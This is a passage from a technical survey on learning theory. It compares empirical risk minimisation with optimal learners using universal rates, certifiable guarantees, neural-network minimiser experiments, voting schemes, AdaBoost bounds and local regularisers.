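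An infinite star number is necessary for ERM to have a (log n)/n rate on a fixed distribution, but it isn't sufficient. The class must have an infinite sequence of blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more points, where each block is still a star after the learner has seen all earlier blocks, and all the stars have the same centre. Some classes have stars of every size, but only with different centres. For these classes, ERM's worst-case rate is (log n)/n, but every ERM achieves a rate of 1/n on each fixed distribution.

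The last row of the table uses blocks of 2^i points, one for each i. Each hypothesis is positive on at least half the points of one block and 0 everywhere else. A learner can answer 0 until a positive example reveals the block, which leaves only finitely many hypotheses. But if all labels are 0, a bad ERM can choose a block with at least half its points unseen and label those points positive. If a block of 2^40 points has total probability 1%, this ERM has an error of at least 0.5% with probability at least 1/2, even after 27 trillion examples. A distribution with a suitable sequence of such blocks makes this ERM's error fall as slowly as we like. No rule can PAC-learn this class, because its VC dimension is infinite, but on each fixed distribution the best rule does far better than this worst-case result suggests.

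These four rates are for the worst ERM. Hanneke and Xu left the rates of the best ERM to later work.

### Noisy labels

The agnostic rate of 1/√n also depends on changing the distribution with n. Suppose H contains only "always 0" and "always 1", and each label is 1 with probability 0.51. ERM picks the wrong hypothesis about 2.3% of the time after 10,000 examples, but less than one time in a billion after 100,000. An adversary has to move the probability closer to 0.5 as n grows to keep the excess risk near 1/√n.

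*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* found three rates for the worst ERM. Finite classes have rate e^(−n), classes of infinite VC dimension have arbitrarily slow rates, and infinite classes of finite VC dimension have rate o(n^(−1/2)). For these last classes, the excess risk multiplied by √n tends to zero on every distribution, but possibly very slowly.

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, January 2026) determined the optimal rates. For half-planes and for thresholds on the real line, the optimal rate is o(n^(−1/2)), the same category as ERM's. For thresholds or single points on the natural numbers, the best rule comes as close to an exponential rate as we like, for example e^(−n/ln n), while ERM is limited to o(n^(−1/2)). With noise, then, these categories no longer show the logarithmic gap, but they still show the larger one. They are also too coarse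 to show the factor of √ln(1/L*) between ERM and the best learner in the worst case, because L* is a constant on any fixed distribution.

### Competing with a learner that knows the distribution

Universal rates describe how the error falls once the sample is large enough, and how large that is depends on the distribution. A stricter requirement is that one learner do nearly as well, on every distribution of unlabelled points and at every sample size, as a learner designed for that distribution. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi showed in 2013 that this is impossible in general. For some classes, learners that know the distribution quickly reach a low error, but whatever the sample size, any learner that doesn't know it does little better than guessing on some distribution.

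*Relatively Smart* weakened the demand in March 2026. It credits a tailored learner only with an error that can be certified from unlabelled data. A certifier takes the unlabelled sample and outputs an error estimate. On every distribution, the average estimate must be at least the tailored learner's true error.

For example, suppose every hypothesis gives one label to 90% of a trillion points and the other label to the rest. On the uniform distribution, predicting the more common label in the sample soon gives an error of 10%. This rule can fail badly if the points with the less common label have most of the probability, so a certifier must first check that the distribution is close to uniform. By the paper's formulas, about a billion examples are enough to certify an error of 40%, ignoring constants. With fewer than 100 billion examples, the worst ERM has an error of at least 80%, because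 it can still fit the sample with a hypothesis whose majority label is wrong.

The paper proved that the one-inclusion graph algorithm competes with every guarantee certifiable with m examples if it gets about m² examples. For any η between 0 and 1, em²/η examples give it an error of at most e times the certifiable error, plus η. For some classes, no learner can do this with substantially fewer than m² examples. The paper left open whether ERM has any such guarantee.

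*Relatively Smart II* (Dughmi and Pour, September 2026) proved that with order m² examples, every ERM, however it breaks ties, has an error within a constant factor of the best certifiable error, plus a small constant. In the proof, m examples drawn from a random pool of order m² points contain few repeats, so a certifier can't distinguish the pool from the original distribution. A tailored learner with a low certified error must therefore also do well on the pool. But on any m points that learner can output at most 2^m functions, one for each labelling, so on the pool every hypothesis in H must be close to one of at most 2^(m+1) functions. The logarithm of this number is only of order m, so an argument like the one for finite classes covers every consistent hypothesis.

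By this measure, the worst ERM is about as good as any learner can be. But the measure doesn't reflect differences smaller than squaring the sample size, such as logarithmic factors. The guarantee also holds only if the distribution can be arbitrary. If the learner knows that the distribution comes from a restricted family, even one example may be enough to identify it. *Relatively Smart* builds such a family by attaching to each point a tag that identifies the distribution. A learner that reads the tag can use the best rule for that distribution, but the hypotheses don't depend on the tags, so ERM and the one-inclusion graph algorithm cannot match that learner.

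Extra unlabelled data can remove the need for more labels. Dughmi and Pour give a learner that needs only m labelled examples and on the order of m² unlabelled ones. But no learner that can access H only through a polynomial number of calls to ERM can use unlabelled data to save a substantial part of the labels on every class, even if it knows the distribution exactly.

### Steering a network to a bad minimiser

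Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested whether ordinary training could end at a minimiser as bad as those the worst ERMs choose. They copied each training image several times, blanked out random pixels in each copy and gave each copy a random label. Training an image classifier on these copies gave them a bad starting point, from which they continued training on the original images with the correct labels.

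The results below are for a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. Each figure is the average test accuracy over five runs. Training accuracy on the correct labels was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Training on the correct labels | Ordinary start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
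| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With randomly cropped and flipped images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

In the first row, both networks minimise the number of training errors on the same data, but one makes nearly three times as many test errors as the other. The experimenters used random labels to construct the bad start, so they didn't need to know the correct ones. They found the same pattern in four network architectures on four sets of images, where the bad start lowered test accuracy by up to 40 percentage points.

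Plain gradient descent stays near the bad start. It moved 0.21 times the length of the final weight vector, compared with 0.95 times from an ordinary start. With all three additions, training moved 12.4 times the final length from the bad start, so the final weight vector must be less than a tenth as long as the initial one. Momentum changes neither the training data nor the loss, so the minimisers are the same as for plain gradient descent, yet it removes nearly all of the difference between the two starts. The quality of the minimiser that training reaches therefore depends on how training moves through the space of weights, as well as on which minimisers exist.

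### Drawing networks at random

Perhaps bad minimisers are rare. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this with guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits all the training data, and with a search method that uses no gradients. With small training sets, both had test accuracy comparable to stochastic gradient descent. The restriction to small sets matters because the number of guesses grows so fast with the number of examples. If a random network had an independent 50% chance of getting each label right, fitting 30 examples would take about a billion guesses.

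Buzaglo and co-authors gave a theoretical explanation in 2024, for networks whose weights can take only q different values. Suppose a small network of width w labels all data correctly, and the learner draws a random network of width W and depth D. To make the large network compute the same function, it is enough to fix roughly wWD of its weights, mostly at zero, so that the small network runs inside it undisturbed. The other weights can be anything. A random large network therefore matches the small one with probability at least about q^(−wWD). As in the bound for finite classes, a network with error above ε fits n examples with probability at most e^(−εn). Among networks that fit the data, the expected share with error above ε is then at most

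e^(−εn) · q^(wWD),

which is small once n exceeds wWD·ln q/ε. For w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 5, the product wWD is 50,000, while the large network has about five million weights. The finite-class bound for the worst ERM would use the larger number, so it would require about 100 times as many examples.

Choosing at random does badly in some of the earlier examples, such as the class of subsets of at most 10 out of 1,000 points, where the learner draws each function with equal probability. In a network, different settings of the weights can compute the same function. Functions that a small network can compute have many such settings, so a uniform choice of weights strongly favours those functions.

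Madhow and Wang's *Deep lifts* (October 2026) extended this result to networks of any depth with continuous weights. An exact copy of the small network then has probability zero, so the proof uses copies with slightly different weights. This generally introduces an additional factor of the small network's depth d, and the error is at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithms. The paper also allows an adversary to corrupt m of the n labels, although the random network must still fit the corrupted labels. The error bound is then of order W(wD + m)d/n. With a fixed fraction of corrupted labels and enough data, the bound becomes W times that fraction, up to logarithms. For W = 1,000, the guarantee is therefore vacuous unless fewer than about one label in a thousand is corrupted.

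Both bounds grow with the width W, but they are upper bounds, so they don't prove that wide networks do worse. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proved that this can happen in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network in which the learner writes an unknown matrix as a product of several others. Guess and check predicts worse as the factors become wider, and is then provably worse than gradient descent, though it predicts better as the number of factors grows. The agreement between random and trained networks in the 2023 experiments therefore does not hold for all wide networks.

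### What a learning curve can reveal

None of these experiments contradicts the worst-case theorems, because a good result for a typical network on CIFAR-10 doesn't rule out bad results on other distributions or for the worst network. Liu and colleagues showed that the choice among minimisers can greatly affect test accuracy on natural images, but they compared networks at a fixed training-set size, so their results don't show how much extra data would make up for the bad start. The experiments also can't measure how far ordinary training is from the best learner, because nobody knows the lowest error that any rule could achieve on these images.

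A logarithmic factor would also be hard to see in a learning curve. Between 1,000 and a million examples, ln n only doubles, so (log n)/n shrinks at nearly the same rate as n^(−0.9). To distinguish that from 1/n, an experimenter would have to measure the exponent to within about 0.1 and rule out every other cause of such a small difference.

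## What should the designer of a learner take from this?

A designer should first look for a better way to choose among the hypotheses that fit the data, because this costs no extra data and often little extra computation. If every member of H is a poor choice, the learner has to vote, mix hypotheses or predict each point separately. The remedy depends on where the loss comes from:

| Source of the loss | Remedy | Price |
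|---|---|---|
| Some ERMs are bad and others good | Better tie-breaking, as in the closure algorithm or the support vector machine | A separate proof for each kind of class |
| Every ERM is bad in a high-dimensional convex problem | A penalty on length, or one pass of stochastic gradient descent | A penalty weight or step size to set |
| Squared loss with a list of candidates | A mixture of two candidates | An output that is not one of the candidates |
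| Every proper binary learner needs the extra logarithm | A vote among ERMs | Several hypotheses to train and store |
| Many labels, and no proper learner succeeds | A separate prediction for each point | A graph that can be exponentially large or infinite |

### Choosing among the minimisers

Good tie-breaking can improve the numerical value of the guarantee as well as its order of growth. Half-spaces in 19 dimensions have VC dimension 20. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the classical bound limits the error of an arbitrary consistent half-space to 4.7%. The stable compression bound for the support vector machine is 0.65%, which is a good reason to check whether other candidate rules are stable compression schemes too.

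### The cost of a vote

If no such rule is available, a vote among ERMs gives the optimal order for every binary class. The known votes differ greatly in cost. For about a million examples (4^10), d = 10 and δ = 0.01, they need:

| Rule | ERM calls | Examples per call | Hypotheses to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ERM | 1 | all | 1 |
| Majority-of-three | 3 | a third | 3 |
| Bagging | 345 | 2% to 100% | 345 |
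| Hanneke's vote | 59,049 | two thirds | 59,049 |
| Boosted vote (explained below) | order of 290 | 5,500 | order of 16 |

Majority-of-three can even be faster to train than a single ERM. If training time grows with the square of the number of examples, three runs, each on a third of the data, take a third as long in total as one run on all of it. Larsen says Hanneke's algorithm has had little practical impact partly because it uses a large number of voters.

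The boosted vote comes from *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*. The learner draws a few large subsamples and runs a boosting algorithm on each, with ERM as the base learner and only 550d examples per ERM call. It then picks one hypothesis at random from each boosted vote and takes a majority vote of these. For most new points, there is at least a 3/4 chance that at least 3/4 of the hypotheses in a boosted vote classify the point correctly. A randomly picked hypothesis is then correct with probability at least 9/16, so a majority of enough such hypotheses is almost always correct.

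This learner takes less time to train and more to predict, because it tests each new hypothesis on the whole subsample. That tradeoff is worthwhile when ERM is slow on large samples. In the paper's example, the perceptron runs on points that a line can separate only by a margin of about 1/√n, and it may need about n passes over such data. With a million examples, bagging then takes on the order of 10^12 steps. The boosted vote takes about 2·10^8, ignoring constants, because each pass covers only 1,650 examples.

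### AdaBoost

Boosting has a gap like that of ERM. It starts from a weak learner, which finds a hypothesis with error at most 1/2 − γ for any weighting of the examples. AdaBoost, the standard boosting algorithm, runs the weak learner on a sequence of weightings and outputs a weighted vote of the resulting hypotheses.

*Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (Larsen and Ritzert, 2022) shows that the optimal number of examples is of order d/(γ²ε) + ln(1/δ)/ε, where d is the VC dimension of the weak learner's hypotheses. *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert, 2023) proves that AdaBoost can need at least ln(1/ε) times as many. The best upper bound it cites for AdaBoost has two logarithmic factors. For d = 10, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and δ, the optimal number is 100,000, and AdaBoost's worst case is between 460,000 and 6.4 million.

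The proof is another coupon collector argument. AdaBoost gives every training example a positive weight, so an adversarial weak learner can identify the points missing from the sample. It returns hypotheses that do slightly better than chance on the weighted sample but slightly worse than chance on a group of missing points, and these errors add up in the final vote. The argument fails if the weak learner receives only a random part of the data in each round, though this doesn't prove that such a variant is optimal.

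A vote removes the loss here too. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Mathiasen (2024), in *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning*, split the data into fifths, run AdaBoost on each and take a majority. They proved that the expected error has the optimal order. With a million examples and γ = 0.1, the formulas give these numbers of calls to the weak learner, again without constants:

| Algorithm | Calls to the weak learner |
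|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 1,400 |
| Majority of five AdaBoosts | 6,100 |
| Bagging with AdaBoost | 25,000 |
| Larsen and Ritzert's vote | 79 million |

The proof needs five voters because it uses a weak bound for a single AdaBoost run. With m examples per voter, the points where one voter errs with probability about 2^(−i) have total probability at most of order 4^i·d/(γ²m). A vote of five is wrong only if at least three voters err, which has probability of order 8^(−i) at such a point. The product of these two bounds halves each time i increases by one, so the sum over i stays of order d/(γ²m). With three voters, two errors are enough to make the vote wrong, and their probability, of order 4^(−i), only cancels the 4^i, so the terms don't shrink. The paper conjectures that three voters suffice.

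It also reports a pilot experiment on real data and on the distribution from the AdaBoost lower bound. Bagging with AdaBoost did best on small data sets, while the majority of five showed signs of doing better on large ones. One plausible reason is that a fifth of a small data set is too little to train a good voter.

### Penalties that depend on the test point

With many labels, votes among ERMs can fail, and the one-inclusion graph is usually too large to build. Even with two labels, for the class of subsets of at most 10 points, the graph on 1,000 different points has 2.7·10^23 vertices, and the algorithm needs a new graph for each new point. Researchers have therefore looked for a simpler rule.

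Ordinary regularisation adds a penalty ψ(h) to the training loss and outputs the hypothesis in H with the lowest total. Because the output belongs to H, regularisation can't learn a class that only improper learners can learn. A local regulariser is a penalty ψ(h, x) that also depends on the test point x. To label x, the learner uses the hypothesis with the lowest penalty at x among those that fit the sample. It can use different hypotheses for different points, so it can be improper.

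This is enough for the class of label-naming hypotheses whose sets contain exactly 500 of 1,000 points. Let the penalty ψ be 1 if x is in the hypothesis's set and 0 otherwise. As long as all training labels are *, the learner predicts * at a new point, unless the sample has ruled out every set that avoids that point. Once a training label names the target's set, only the target fits the sample. This simple penalty therefore makes the class easy to learn, even though every proper learner fails on it.

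In *Regularization and Optimal Multiclass Learning*, Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2024) proved that a more general penalty works for every learnable class with a finite or countable set of labels. The penalty may depend on the unlabelled training points as well as on x, and the resulting learner's worst-case leave-one-out error is within a factor of 2 of the best possible. They define the penalty by repeatedly removing the labelling with the fewest edges from the one-inclusion graph, and giving lower penalties to labellings removed later. In the Cantor class, the all-* labelling has the most edges, so they remove it last and give it the lowest penalty.

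*PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) likens the use of unlabelled points to unsupervised pre-training, because the learner chooses its preferences before using the labels. But in general, computing this penalty still requires the one-inclusion graph, so the theorem gives the optimal learner a familiar form without making it easier to compute.

The 2024 paper also showed that a penalty based only on h and x can fail, but this result depends on adding the penalty to the average training error. One mistake raises that average by only 1/n, so a fixed penalty that breaks ties correctly on a small sample can outweigh mistakes on a large one. In *Open Problem*, the same group (Asilis, Devic and colleagues, 2024) removed this difficulty by letting the learner choose only among consistent hypotheses, and asked whether local regularisers could then learn every learnable class.

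Local regularizers can't learn every learnable multiclass problem. *Local Regularizers Are Not Transductive Learners* (Jafar, Asilis and Dughmi, 2025) proved this for worst-case leave-one-out error, and *Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability* (Hou, July 2026) proved it for PAC learning.

In Hou's class, each point is a tournament in which every two of q players meet once. Each hypothesis corresponds to one pair of players and labels a tournament with the name of whoever won their match. One rule learns this class from ln(2/δ)/ε examples, or 530 for ε = δ = 0.01. It predicts the only name it has seen until a second name appears, and those two players are the pair.

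A local regulariser must rank all pairs of players for each test tournament without using the training sample. Suppose player v won the target match in every training tournament. Each of v's other matches also fits all n examples with probability 2^(−n), so with about 2^n players, about one wrong pair fits them all. If the regulariser ranks this pair ahead of the target and v lost that match in the test tournament, the learner names the wrong player.

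The ranking can avoid all such mistakes only if it puts every match a player won ahead of every match that player lost. Suppose that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Then AB must come before CA because of A, CA before BC because of C, and BC before AB because of B, which is impossible. A quarter of all triples in a random tournament form such a cycle. For every sample size, some distribution therefore gives the learner an average error of at least 1/(48e), or about 0.8%, while the simple rule makes no mistakes on it. Since the proof treats each sample size separately, it also covers rankings that change with the number of examples.

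Unlabelled training tournaments solve this problem because the penalty can then favour pairs whose match had the same winner in every training tournament and in the test tournament. If v is the only name among the training labels, the learner answers v whenever some surviving pair allows it, so it makes no more mistakes than the simple rule.

Penalties that depend only on h and x can still help with particular problems. *Open Problem* cites a result by Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy for linear regression with squared loss. Their rule favours functions with small values at the test point, and it outperforms every learner that outputs a linear function.

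### What the constants mean in practice

At ε = 0.01, the factor ln(1/ε) is only 4.6, while the proved constants for optimal binary learners in the realizable case range from about 10 to 10 million. The theorems therefore rank rules by how their errors shrink as n grows, but they don't predict which rule wins at a given n. For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, we can calculate when each optimal bound becomes smaller than the classical bound for any single ERM:

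| Rule | Constant in its bound | Examples needed for a smaller bound than ERM's |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of one-inclusion rules | 9.64 | 180 |
| Hanneke's vote | 1,800 | about 10^474 |
| Majority-of-three | 10^7 | about 10^2,200,000 |

These constants reflect the proofs more than the rules. In the class of subsets of at most 10 out of 1,000 points, we can calculate the errors directly. Suppose all labels are negative and the learner has 3,000 uniform examples. The base learner is the largest-set ERM, which picks its unseen points either at random or in numerical order. With 240 bags, as Larsen's formula requires for δ = 0.01, the average numbers of mislabelled points are approximately:

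| Rule | Random choice | Lowest numbers first |
|---|---|---|
| One ERM on all the data | 10 | 10 |
| Vote on thirds | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| Vote on bags of 3,000 draws | 0 | 3.3 |
| Vote on bags of 60 draws | 0 | 10 |

Larsen's theorem covers both bag sizes with the same unspecified constant, but with numerical order the small bags do no better than a single ERM. Each small bag omits most of the training points, so nearly all voters mislabel the same ten lowest numbers.

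In binary classification, a vote among classifiers trained on thirds of the data can reduce the data needed by a small logarithmic factor if the ERM is bad, but it can need nearly three times as much data if the ERM is good. The possible gains are much larger in other settings. With squared loss, mixing candidates improves the order of the excess risk from 1/√n to 1/n, and with many labels the gap has no upper limit. A large constant is less likely to cancel the advantage in these settings.

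For a particular task, a designer can compare two trained classifiers on held-out data. Suppose their true error rates are 1% and 0.5%. On 2,400 fresh examples, the worse one makes 12 more mistakes on average, and the standard deviation of this difference is at most about 6. The comparison will usually identify the better classifier, and the designer doesn't need to know any constants to make it.

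### Artefact or explanation?

The gap is arguably an artefact of worst-case analysis. The lower bounds for single ERMs and for AdaBoost use base learners designed to mislabel unseen points, unlike ordinary training methods.

Others see the theory as explaining common practice. Larsen presents the bagging theorem as further justification for bagging's wide practical success. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* likens ERM's failure with many labels to the way practical algorithms depart from ERM.

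This explanation is incomplete for bagging. Larsen's theorem assumes that some hypothesis fits the data perfectly, but people also use bagging on noisy data. On such data, the possible gain over a single ERM is only a factor of √ln(1/L*).

The case for regularisation is stronger. In Burla and Livni's convex problem, a small penalty makes learning possible where every ERM fails. In Liu and colleagues' network experiments, a penalty on large weights undid most of the harm from a bad initialisation. Sterkenburg also argues for regularisation without relying on a gap between ERM and other rules. If a class is too rich for uniform convergence, a learner can still have useful guarantees, but only if it fits the training data less closely in exchange for a simpler hypothesis.

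For voting, an experiment could test the two views by changing only how the base learner chooses among consistent hypotheses. If the worst-case gap explains the benefit of voting, then voting should help a lot when the base learner chooses badly and very little when it is a stable learner such as the support vector machine.
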